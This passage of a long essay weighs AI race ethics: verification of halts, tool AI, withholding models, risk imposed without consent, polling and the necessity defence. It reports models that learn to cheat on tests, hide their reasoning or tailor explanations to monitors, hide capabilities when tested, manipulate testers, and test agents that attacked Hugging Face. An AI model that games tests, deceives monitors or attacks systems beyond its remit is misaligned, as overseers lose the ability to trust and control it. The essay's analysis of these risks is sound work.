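Verification, or checking that others are keeping an agreement, is easier for a halt than for pacing. A large data centre uses so much electricity that it is difficult to hide. If a treaty required it to stand idle, an inspector could confirm that by visiting or checking its power supply. Under a pacing agreement, the data centre would keep running, and the inspector would need to find out whether its chips were serving customers or training the next model.

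Amodei's speed limit would be even harder to verify. Nobody outside a company can see which model wrote the code for its successor, so inspectors would need access to staff, computers and records. METR has some of that access at Anthropic, by invitation. It is difficult to imagine a Chinese company admitting American inspectors on the same terms, or an American company admitting Chinese inspectors when it will not show its model architecture to an American nonprofit.

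The draft treaty combines legal bans on dangerous research with monitoring of where chips are and how their owners use them. Its drafters made verification central because they assumed the parties would not trust one another. But no government has tried such checks in a real AI agreement, and the July signatories thought the necessary tools did not yet exist. Until somebody builds them, the most realistic international agreements are probably those that need the least inspection, such as agreements to idle data centres for a fixed period.

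A defender of racing can therefore say that pacing between rival states is not yet an option. This is a strong objection to signing an agreement this year. It also supports the July statement's request, since building the tools costs little and commits nobody to slowing down.

### Tools instead of general agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, would keep developing AI but not AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* he treats AGI as a combination of three properties: high intelligence, the ability to handle almost any task, and the autonomy to act without supervision. Systems with one or two of these are tools. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but not autonomous. Aguirre would forbid systems strong in all three.

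He would do this partly by limiting computing power, which would need international agreement. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties, and treat safer designs more leniently. A country could introduce the liability rules without waiting for others, and any company could decide to sell only tools.

In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the book, Aguirre argues that AGI would be dangerous even if developers managed to make it obedient. It would still threaten every rival of the people who commanded it, so the danger of a pre-emptive war would remain. Safety filters can stop a model from helping to make a bomb, but not from replacing workers or concentrating wealth, because its owners are allowed to use it for those things. If he is right, pacing is not enough, because researchers might solve alignment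 in a few more years without anyone settling who should be in charge of the aligned system.

His own argument also narrows to two options at one point. He lists four ways a race to AGI can end: the racers stop, one of them wins, they destroy each other's ability to continue, or they all reach superintelligence at about the same time. After arguing that no human group can really win, he concludes that the race must end either in catastrophic conflict or with AI as the winner. That conclusion omits the possibility that the racers stop. He means to describe a race that nobody stops, and his book argues for stopping it, but quoted alone, the sentence is a false dilemma.

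The proposal would give up the work that autonomous AI could do. That loss would be smaller than under a full halt, because narrow systems could still contribute to medicine and science. The tools option therefore directly challenges the argument "build it or die anyway".

The main danger is that tools will turn into agents. Aguirre himself describes how a chief executive whose competitors take fast, good advice from AI will feel pressure to take it too, and after a while will do little more than approve what it recommends. Anybody can then remove the approval step and let the program act on its own advice. Companies already sell agents, and customers like them, so a ban on autonomy would take away something people use every day. Liability might work better because it needs no sharp boundary. A developer would owe more as its product came closer to AGI and did more damage. But liability can't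 deter damage so great that nobody is left to sue.

### Building models without releasing them

A company can also train a powerful model and keep it from the public, which needs no treaty, waiver or new law. Anthropic, for example, did this in a limited form when it delayed releasing its Mythos models. When it began sharing Mythos Preview with more than 40 organisations in April 2026, it expected rivals to match the model within 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

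OpenAI similarly slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it concluded that the model had reached that level in cybersecurity. It still announced a broad release, with the strongest hacking abilities initially open only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In these cases developers withheld models temporarily, by delaying release and restricting the version they released.

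By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating the more drastic options of keeping future models for internal use or stopping training altogether. Many doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which reports on Axios interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Their main worries were that rewarding models for passing tests can teach them to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them.

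A middle course would let selected businesses and scientists use the models without giving the public their full capabilities, which could preserve some of the benefits. Business Today's *Stop training new models* mentions this among the ideas under consideration. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was open until a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof made with an unreleased version of Claude, as Daily Sabah also reports. Readers can check such a proof without access to the model.

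Anthropic replied to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. The company is right, because withholding a model protects against misuse by customers but does much less to stop the model from escaping, a spy from stealing it or a small group inside the company from gaining too much power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test at OpenAI, and no customer was involved.

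Withholding could even speed up the race. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plan to sell it, and said that it routinely trains experimental models it does not intend to release. A model that writes code and generates data for an AI company helps build the next model, whether or not the public can buy it. If every company worked this way, the most advanced models would keep improving while voters, regulators and independent researchers saw only older ones.

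Two of Amodei's proposals would reduce this problem. Risk assessments before internal use would alert regulators to hidden models, and a waiting period would delay the models' use in AI research. A company makes a real sacrifice if it withholds a model and leaves it idle, but it mainly gives up sales if it uses the withheld model to build a stronger one.

### What a single company can do

Defenders of the companies can accept that humanity has all these options but deny that these help Anthropic or OpenAI decide what to do. No company can sign a treaty or make its rivals slow down. This is a sound defence against the charge of ignoring the option of a halt.

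But it doesn't excuse a company from every option. A company can admit evaluators, delay a training run, keep a new model out of AI research and refuse to release it, and Anthropic has recently done versions of all four. OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face attack, as Altman acknowledged in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both companies therefore had several options between developing AI at full speed and closing down.

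Companies can also change what governments can do. An executive who says that only binding rules would help has a reason to spend money and political influence on getting them. The attempt can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail, as in the invented example where a slowdown needed only a one-in-six chance of success. A company can fairly say that a slowdown was unavailable to it if it lobbied hard for one and lost, but it has much less basis for saying so if it never tried.

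### Who chooses the extremes

Pacing is attractive partly because it sounds moderate, and Amodei calls his course a middle way. But any policy can be in the middle if its supporter chooses the right extremes. Pacing is the compromise between full speed and a permanent ban, but if the extremes are pacing and a permanent ban, the compromise is a temporary halt.

Mowshowitz made this complaint about Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In his response, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he accuses Amodei of an "asymmetric bothsidesism" that makes Amodei look like the sensible person between two unreasonable camps. Amodei had warned against "doomerism", which he called a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk, and criticised people who demanded extreme action without enough evidence. Mowshowitz replies that these labels lower the status of more worried people without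 answering their arguments. He adds that a popular social media summary of the essay presented Amodei as the sensible person in the middle.

Amodei's supporters can answer that he was criticising a style of argument, and that some people in the more worried camp did go too far. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He considers the 2023 call for a six-month pause a mistake, and says several proposed laws set their limits on computing power too low. He also accepts that governments should intervene as narrowly as they can while still doing enough. But he objects that Anthropic has used this principle against California's SB 1047, a bill that was already narrow.

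Moderation is therefore no evidence for or against a policy. Amodei's middle way excluded slowing down in January but included it by September because of new evidence of danger. The earlier position had sounded just as moderate.

Amodei's present position is similarly ambiguous. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which combines a claim about what is possible with one about what is good. Mowshowitz wants him to separate the two by answering a question from the writer Scott Alexander, who asks whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei said yes, his only remaining objection would be that the parties will not agree, and better verification might one day remove that objection. If he said no, he would be choosing to continue even when nobody forced him to. His case would then depend on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies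 can build it safely, and China would no longer be part of the argument.

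## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

Even if a developer could show that building superintelligence is better than every alternative, including pacing and a halt, they would still need premise (3) of the shared argument, that taking the better option is permissible even if it endangers people who have not agreed. Most people accept this in some cases and reject it in others. For example, a bus driver may swerve to avoid a child, even though this puts the passengers at some risk. But a doctor may not secretly give her patients an untested drug, even if she expects it to do more good than harm.

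### Wrong without harm

Imposing a risk on people means exposing them to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Adam is unhurt, but Rowe thinks that on several plausible accounts Beth has wronged him, and few people would excuse her just because she missed him.

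The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a bridge with a 50 percent chance of collapsing under a very heavy load. The people in charge decide not to reinforce it, and it holds. Anyone who judges decisions only by their actual results has to say that the decision was correct, and that is hard to believe.

Häggström finds the same pattern in the history of AI. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and thought this very unlikely, but still wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, added that these risks needed more research, and released it. Neither disaster happened. Each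 safe outcome is some evidence that the danger was small, but the people in charge did not have that evidence when they decided.

### Why a flat ban would forbid driving

A rule that completely forbade endangering people without their agreement would forbid driving through a town where other people live, because every journey slightly raises their chance of being killed. Robert Nozick saw the general difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he asked how slight a probability of harm is enough to violate someone's rights.

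Permitting any risk below a certain probability of harm, such as one in a million, would allow driving. But Nozick pointed out that the rights tradition has no such threshold for the size of a harm. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights just as stealing a car does, so it is hard to see why a small probability should be exempt when a small theft is not. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed rights and risks in her essay *Imposing Risks* (1986), and philosophers still have not agreed on an answer.

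Many everyday actions have major long-run effects that nobody can foresee, and some of those effects will be harmful. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue that anyone who accepts the usual moral constraints on doing harm should therefore try to do as little as possible, which is absurd. This argument does little to excuse AI developers, because it concerns unforeseeable harms, whereas many developers foresee a possible catastrophe and some have estimated its probability.

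Decker uses the driving example to defend AGI. He thinks people who oppose it because it endangers others are hypocrites, since they drive to work and give each other the flu. He adds that once they argue about which probabilities are acceptable, they have conceded that only consequences matter. His first point is a good objection to a flat ban on endangering others, but the second does not follow. A court can treat driving at 100 miles an hour as worse than driving at 40 without asking how much the driver enjoyed the speed. Similarly, a person can think that the size of a risk determines whether it violates someone's rights, and still deny that benefits to other people make up for the violation.

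### Adding up the expected benefits

Philosophers have proposed three main ways to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. In one, utilitarians usually compare expected benefits with expected harms, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

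However, a utilitarian also has to count the lives that AI might save. At the current rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, 8,000 ordinary deaths take a little over an hour. If releasing a model brought forward the end of all those deaths by two hours, a one-in-a-million risk would be worth taking on this simple count. Larger risks need a larger gain in time:

| Risk of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Time in which as many people die anyway |
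|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 68 minutes |
| 1% | 80 million | About 15 months |
| 2% | 160 million | About 2 years and 7 months |
| 10% | 800 million | About 13 years |

This count favors AI, because it assumes that AI would prevent every death and treats the death of a child as no worse than that of a 90-year-old. It also leaves out future generations. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. If that number replaces eight billion, a one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, as many as die in about 160 years at the current rate. The delay justified to avoid such a risk therefore grows from an hour to more than a century if people who do not yet exist count.

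Häggström does not want to base his argument on such numbers. He notes that decision theorists have long disagreed about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He now also sees the appeal to future generations as an impractical detour, because he thinks AI might kill everyone alive today by 2030.

The expected-benefit approach also ignores who bears the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death and exposing 100 people to a 1 percent chance each. The first option results in 0.9 expected deaths and the second in one, so a utilitarian must choose the first, although many people would think it unfair to expose one person to so much danger. *Risk Ethics* objects that, on this approach, a large enough gain for one person can always justify a loss for another, and it makes no moral difference whether I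 take a risk myself or make you take it for my benefit. The approach could therefore justify a launch that killed the poor and enriched shareholders, if the shareholders gained enough.

### A right not to be endangered

People who think in terms of rights start with the person put at risk. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to keep a right against risk without banning ordinary activities. One is to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. The other is to accept that strong enough reasons can override the right.

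AI is an easy case for the threshold approach if the insiders' estimates are roughly right. Any threshold that permits driving but forbids playing Russian roulette with strangers would also forbid a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and probably a 1 percent chance. Nozick's worry about where to draw the line matters little for a risk so far above it. A defender who accepts thresholds should therefore argue that the real risk is tiny, as some researchers believe.

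Hansson (2003) develops the second approach in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*. He begins with a right not to be exposed to risk, which can be overridden. In his view, other people may expose someone to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger each other, but each also gets to drive. The risks and benefits exchanged can differ in kind, so a man who never drives might accept the danger from lorries because they bring his food.

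This test can be applied to AI with the example of a farmer in a poor country. If a company in San Francisco causes a catastrophe, she will die along with its shareholders, but she does nothing that endangers them to a similar degree. A defender can answer that she may gain more than they do, because she has no doctor and AI could give her one. That would be a good answer if somebody guaranteed her that benefit. At present she bears the risk and can only hope for the benefit, and no agreement entitles her to a share.

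Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that people who impose risks have rights too. A flat ban on imposing risk would violate those rights by stopping everyone from acting, which is another reason to reject it. Researchers have an interest in being free to investigate what they like, and supporters of a halt have to justify restricting that freedom. But it is hard to see how that interest could outweigh other people's interest in staying alive.

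People who impose risks often compensate those they harm, for example through insurance. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* suggests that it is also wrong to impose a risk of harm too great for anyone to realistically repair. Human extinction is clearly such a harm, since nobody would remain to repair anything. But nobody can repair a death on the road either, so the principle must allow small risks of irreparable harm if it is to permit driving. Extinction still differs from a fatal crash, after which society can support the victim's family and lower the speed limit.

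### What each person could object to

Contractualists ask whether an action can be justified to each person it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time and do not add them up, so a million mild headaches do not outweigh one death.

*The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) discusses whether to compare people's objections to a policy before or after its outcomes are known. Suppose a city lets delivery vans use its streets. Each resident gains some convenience and faces a tiny chance of being run over. Beforehand (*ex ante*), everyone has reason to accept the vans. Afterwards (*ex post*), a few residents are dead, and their objection to the vans is much stronger than anyone's objection to waiting for a parcel. The ex post view takes the victims seriously but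 seems to forbid many valuable activities. The ex ante view permits those activities, but could also permit a policy that is certain to kill somebody, provided nobody knows who it will be.

An invented example shows how much the timing matters for AI. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, and that waiting 15 years would lower that risk to 2 percent. If the launch succeeds, it adds 20 years to the life of anyone who can get the new treatments. The table shows how many more years each person can expect to live, ignoring other uncertainties.

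| Person | Launch now | Launch in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Has 10 years left | 27 | 10 |
| Has 70 years left | 81 | 88.5 |
| Has 40 years left, but could not get the treatments | 36 | 39.5 |

The old woman with 10 years left loses 17 years of expected life if the others wait, because she dies before the launch. The child with 70 years left loses only 7.5 years if they go ahead without waiting. If we judge objections before the outcome is known and measure them in years, the old woman has the strongest one, so contractualism can favour speed. But contractualists do not have to measure objections in years. The child can object that somebody risked killing her, while the old woman can object that nobody hurried to give her a treatment that has never existed. The third person can object that he bears the risk and gets nothing for it.

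If a launch today killed everyone, the child would lose her remaining 70 years and the 20 extra, far more than the old woman loses by waiting. On the simplest ex post view, which compares losses after the fact, a chance of only one in ten would not excuse the launch. But a launch in 15 years could also kill the child, and someone who ignores probabilities must object to that 2 percent risk almost as strongly. This reasoning leads towards never launching, and also towards never driving. Anyone who wants to use the ex post view against AI companies therefore has to give probabilities some role.

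### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a thought experiment. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would politely decline. Häggström thinks that Altman, who was about to release GPT-5, had even more reason for restraint, because nobody knew the probability of disaster, the stakes were vastly greater, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he was putting at risk.

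The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, because the passengers would gain only five minutes, while developers hope to save lives. In a closer comparison, one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. The jump might then be reasonable, though the driver would have to consider the odds of making it and whether there was another bridge. But he should still ask the passengers, so Häggström's point about permission holds.

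The most quoted figure for an acceptable level of risk comes from *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post by Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working with OpenAI on ways to identify AI-generated text. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

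Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest extinction risk at which someone would still let AI development continue. He also explains the 2 percent partly by the hope that AI could rescue humanity from other dangers. Aaronson did express that hope, but his definition is about knowledge, and a person could reasonably accept a higher risk to prevent a nuclear war than to understand quantum gravity. Aaronson has since become far more alarmed, and writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation.

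Häggström gives no figure for the risk he would accept, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at a double-digit percentage. He wants developers to show that a model's risk is small before they release it. Whatever its value, a Faust parameter describes only the risk that one person would accept. If Aaronson would accept 2 percent and his neighbour would accept none, a launch that carries any risk cannot respect both limits, since they would share the same fate.

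### Why a limit on each release fails

Suppose that everyone did agree on 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying that limit separately to each new model. If GPT-5 may carry a 2 percent risk, then so may GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude and Gemini. When each release carries an independent 2 percent risk, the chance that humanity survives *n* of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of catastrophe is

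1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each release carries an independent 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18 percent after 10 releases, 51 percent after 35, and 87 percent after 100. A stricter limit only delays this. At 1 percent per release, the chance passes 50 percent at the 69th release.

The formula assumes that each release is a separate gamble, which may be wrong. There may be a 2 percent chance that present safety methods are fatally flawed, and the first powerful model would reveal it. In that case, people who survived the first release would have little to fear from the next one, and the total risk would stay near 2 percent. But each model is more capable than the last, so surviving GPT-5 is little evidence that people would survive a system that can take over the internet. The total risk is probably somewhere between that of one gamble and that of 35 separate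 ones, and a limit on the risk of each release does not stop the risks from accumulating if they are separate.

A better rule would limit the combined risk of all releases. For 35 independent releases to have a combined risk of 2 percent, each could carry a risk of no more than about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700. But a company can't follow such a rule alone, because no company controls how much risk its rivals take. Somebody would have to divide the allowed risk among the companies, which is a job for a government or, since the companies are in several countries, for several governments together.

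They would also need a way to measure the risk. Häggström argues that the companies' safety tests cannot provide one, for three reasons. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. And testing exposes the testers to the model, so a model that was good enough at manipulation could be dangerous before they had finished checking it. Tests can still reveal a danger, but these problems make it very hard to certify a risk of one in 1,700.

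### What collective consent would require

Consent can make a risky act acceptable. Doctors may perform dangerous operations on patients who understand the risks and are free to refuse. Häggström at first finds it plausible that he would likewise have to give informed consent before Altman could put him at risk of death. But the medical rule does not extend easily to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, a single refusal could stop any large project, and technological progress would end. Without vetoes, some people will bear risks they refused, and Hansson, as Häggström quotes him, would not call that informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

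Giving everyone a veto would not clearly favour caution either. A dying patient who hopes that AI will find a cure could veto a halt. If every option endangers somebody and requires unanimous agreement, then no option is permissible. Supporters of a halt might reply that only actions need consent, and that not building AI is not an action. This reply works for a company that decides to stop, but not for a government that forces others to stop, because forcing them is an action.

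Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent from the whole population. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!* he adds that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

Such a vote would count as consent only under several conditions. Voters would need an option to refuse and a government able to carry out the refusal. Otherwise, they would only be choosing who builds superintelligence. They would also need to know how widely experts disagree about the danger. People in other countries would need to be asked too, and many of them, including people in China, cannot choose their government in a free election.

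A majority vote may not be enough to justify imposing the risk. If two passengers in the taxi want to jump the gap and the third does not, their vote hardly gives the driver permission to risk the third one's life. People usually accept losing a vote because the law protects their basic rights and they may win the next one, but there would be no next vote after extinction. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority for steps that nobody could undo, and to divide the decision into smaller steps that a later vote could reverse. Even then, children, who have the most years to lose, could not vote.

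### The surgeon's other patients

In Bostrom's surgery comparison, the patient can hear the odds, ask for a second opinion and refuse, but a developer of advanced AI would impose the risk on everyone at once, including people who had refused it.

Whether people chose a risk matters a great deal, but it does not affect a calculation of average life expectancy. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, distinguishes dangers that people largely choose, such as eating fatty food, from those that a society imposes on them, such as a nearby gas plant. She considers the second kind more controversial because people have less choice about it. Superintelligence would be an extreme example of an imposed risk, since nobody could move away from it.

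Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that the patient would still make the final decision. That is the right principle, but it does not explain how humanity could make such a decision, and no developer is waiting for humanity to make one.

A defender could instead compare the public to an unconscious accident victim. Doctors may operate on her without consent because she can't answer and would die while they waited. But the people whom superintelligence would endanger could answer if someone asked them. The emergency rule also covers only action that cannot wait, so it would not excuse launching this year if a safer launch were possible later.

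Decker predicts that people would risk death for a chance of immortality, but this is only hypothetical consent. A surgeon needs a conscious patient's own consent to operate, even if most people in her condition would agree to the operation. It is also unclear what people would agree to under ideal conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it, and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would maximise their average prospects. Rawls's answer seems to count against gambling with extinction, while Harsanyi's leads back to weighing expected benefits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that either thought experiment helps much with the risks of real societies.

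### Delay, and consent by governments

Defenders of building advanced AI have a strong reply, which is that people who die during a delay did not choose it either. Someone with an incurable cancer has as much right to be heard as someone who fears superintelligence. Supporters of a halt therefore need public consent too, because the government would be stopping willing researchers as well as withholding a benefit. Their one advantage is that voters who regret a halt can try to end it.

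Aaronson gave another reply in 2023, when people asked who had given OpenAI and Google the right to unleash their models on the world. He asked who had given earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, cars and the internet, and by what right anyone could now take AI away. He is right that those technologies were not put to a public vote, but the inventors of the printing press did not think it had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The precedents may excuse releasing the chatbots of 2023, which he was defending, more easily than they excuse building superintelligence.

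The best reply is that elected governments can consent for their citizens. They already approve nuclear power stations, set speed limits and send soldiers to war, even though many voters object. Trump won an election and opposes slowing AI down, so a defender could say that Americans have consented through him.

An American president can consent only for Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the people at risk, and winning an election does not mean that voters have approved a particular danger. When a government licenses a nuclear plant, officials examine the design, set conditions and accept responsibility. Under the White House accord, the companies instead police themselves, so the government has declined to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Amodei's proposed law would let the state block an unsafe model, so elected officials would at least have to say yes or no.

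### What Americans tell pollsters

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the research centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults whether AI in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Sixty-four percent chose "too quickly", including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, and 8 percent chose "too slowly". The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

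A CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points, included the option of stopping AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and more wanted to slow it down. Yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. People could have both if China slowed down as well, but the poll does not show which goal they would give up if China did not.

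Poll results about extinction vary widely with the wording of the question. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. When ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked people in October to rate particular risks, only 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two figures do not conflict, because a person can be concerned about a danger she considers unlikely. In the same October poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally.

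A poll result is not consent, whichever side it favours. Respondents answer in a few seconds, without hearing the evidence, and they know their answers have no consequences. None of these questions was about accepting a stated chance of death in return for a stated benefit, and all the respondents were American. For the same reasons, the 64 percent who think AI is moving too quickly have not consented to a halt, and the CBS poll suggests most of them would oppose one.

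Polls are more useful for testing the claim that the public has already agreed. Only 31 percent of the adults in the AP-NORC survey approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. These results make it difficult to argue that Americans have knowingly handed this decision to their government, let alone to the companies. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the poll, fears losing his job to self-driving trucks. He expected AI to keep evolving and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

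## When choosing the lesser evil justifies a risk to others

A pilot whose engine fails over a city may steer towards a few houses to miss a crowded stadium. The people in the houses have not agreed to this, but few would blame her. She has a lesser-evil justification, which holds that a harmful act is permissible because every alternative is considerably worse. If the choice is forced, this justification is the best support for premise (3) of the shared argument, that taking the better option is permissible even if it endangers people who have not agreed to the risk.

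Choosing the lesser evil justifies harming others only if it prevents considerably more harm than it causes. Many philosophers would let a bystander turn a runaway tram onto one person to save five, but would hesitate to let him kill 100 people to save 101.

### The necessity defence

Criminal defendants make a similar argument, called the necessity defence, when they say they broke the law to prevent something worse. AI companies rarely need this defence, because building frontier AI is generally legal. But the courts' conditions for it make a useful checklist, because judges have long experience assessing claims that someone had no choice.

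The best-known modern version of the lesser-evil defence is section 3.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), which the institute adopted in 1962. It justifies conduct that a person believes is necessary to avoid a harm, if that harm is greater than the one targeted by the law they break and legislators have not already ruled the choice out. The belief can be mistaken, but someone who was reckless or negligent in judging whether the conduct was necessary can still be guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness or negligence.

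Few legislatures have adopted so broad a rule. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* finds that the federal government and most American states have refused to enact any necessity defence, and it calls the code's version bad law almost everywhere. New York has enacted a defence, but it is stricter than the code's (New York State Senate, *Justification; generally*, 2014). California's standard jury instruction is also stricter (Judicial Council of California, *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity*, 2025).

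The standard common-law statement in England comes from Sir James Stephen, a Victorian judge. E-Law Resources' *Re A (conjoined twins)* gives his three requirements. The table compares the four versions.

| Condition | Model Penal Code | New York | California | Stephen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Any harm or evil, with no time limit | An injury about to occur | An emergency threatening significant harm | An inevitable and irreparable evil |
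| Alternatives | The person believes the act is necessary | The act is necessary as an emergency measure | No adequate legal alternative | No more than is reasonably necessary |
| Balance of harm | Harm avoided is greater | Harm avoided clearly outweighs harm caused | The act creates no greater danger | Harm caused is not disproportionate |
| Fault in creating the situation | Limits the defence | Rules it out | Rules it out if the contribution was substantial | Not mentioned |

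In *Re A (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), the English Court of Appeal relied on necessity to hold that doctors could lawfully separate twin girls despite their parents' objections. The operation would kill the weaker twin, but without it both would probably have died within months. Bostrom's argument that people now alive will die anyway has a similar form. But most people alive today can expect to live for decades, and the doctors took the question to a court before they operated.

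### Threat, alternatives and the balance of harm

**A serious and near threat.** Companies that use the replacement argument fear that a careless rival will cause a catastrophe, which is serious enough for any version of the defence. People disagree about whether the threat is near. Courts consider nearness partly because a distant threat leaves time to try something else. A defender can reply that the last chance to act may come long before the harm, as when a ship with a slow leak has to turn back in mid-ocean. The reply is fair for a company that would fall too far behind to catch up if it paused, provided that staying near the front would prevent the harm.

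The American government has a weaker claim, because officials who believe China is a year or more behind cannot easily say that a Chinese victory is imminent. In the "build it or die anyway" argument, the threat is death, which is certain but distant for most people, though near for a patient with months to live.

**No reasonable alternative.** Courts generally expect a defendant to rule out only the alternatives that a reasonable person would probably have considered. A company that claims it must develop AI at full speed fails this condition, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently delayed some of their work and survived. Whether a company must stay in the field at all is more open to dispute. The United States currently fails too. It could bind its own companies and pay for ways to verify an agreement, and it has not seriously tried to negotiate a limit on how powerful models may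 be. If it tried to negotiate and failed, its claim to have no reasonable alternative would be much stronger.

According to Schwartz, writing in the University of Chicago Law Review, American federal courts typically also require that defendants reasonably expected their act to avert the harm directly. A firebreak stops a fire, but building superintelligence first does not by itself stop a careless rival from building it six months later. To meet this requirement, a company would have to explain how it would use its lead, such as by sharing safety methods or helping governments restrain the rival.

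**The harm avoided is greater than the harm caused.** In the earlier example, a careful newcomer adds one percentage point of risk through haste by joining the race, but still cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 20 to 18 percent. It removes 6 points by taking a rival's place 30 percent of the time. It adds 3.3 points of its own and 0.7 points by making its rivals hurry. It therefore avoids 6 points of risk by causing 4.

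That would satisfy the Model Penal Code, but perhaps not New York's requirement that the harm avoided clearly outweigh the harm caused. If the rivals' true risk were 13 percent instead of 20, joining would add slightly more risk than it removed, and nobody can estimate these risks precisely enough to distinguish 13 percent from 20.

The company's case is stronger than the pilot's in one respect. The pilot protects some people by endangering others, but the company and its rivals endanger the same eight billion people, and if the figures are right, each person's risk falls. People therefore have less reason to demand a wide margin on grounds of fairness, though they still have reason to demand one as protection against error, especially when the company makes the estimate itself.

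For a state, the balance depends on how bad it would be to lose. In Katzke and Futerman's example, building avoids more harm than it causes if Chinese domination is more than 44 percent as bad as catastrophe. But if the harm avoided had to be at least twice the harm caused, domination would have to be as bad as catastrophe. People in Brazil or Nigeria would share the risk of catastrophe, and some of them may see less difference between American and Chinese domination than Americans do.

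### Dilemmas of one's own making

The hardest condition for AI developers to meet concerns fault. In California, defendants must show that they "did not substantially contribute to the emergency", as the Court of Appeal quoted the requirement in *People v. Sarnie* (2025). Critics say the companies created the race they now cite, because founders who distrusted one developer kept responding by starting another. Defenders answer that late entrants did not start the race, and that past fault cannot make the worse option right even for a company that did.

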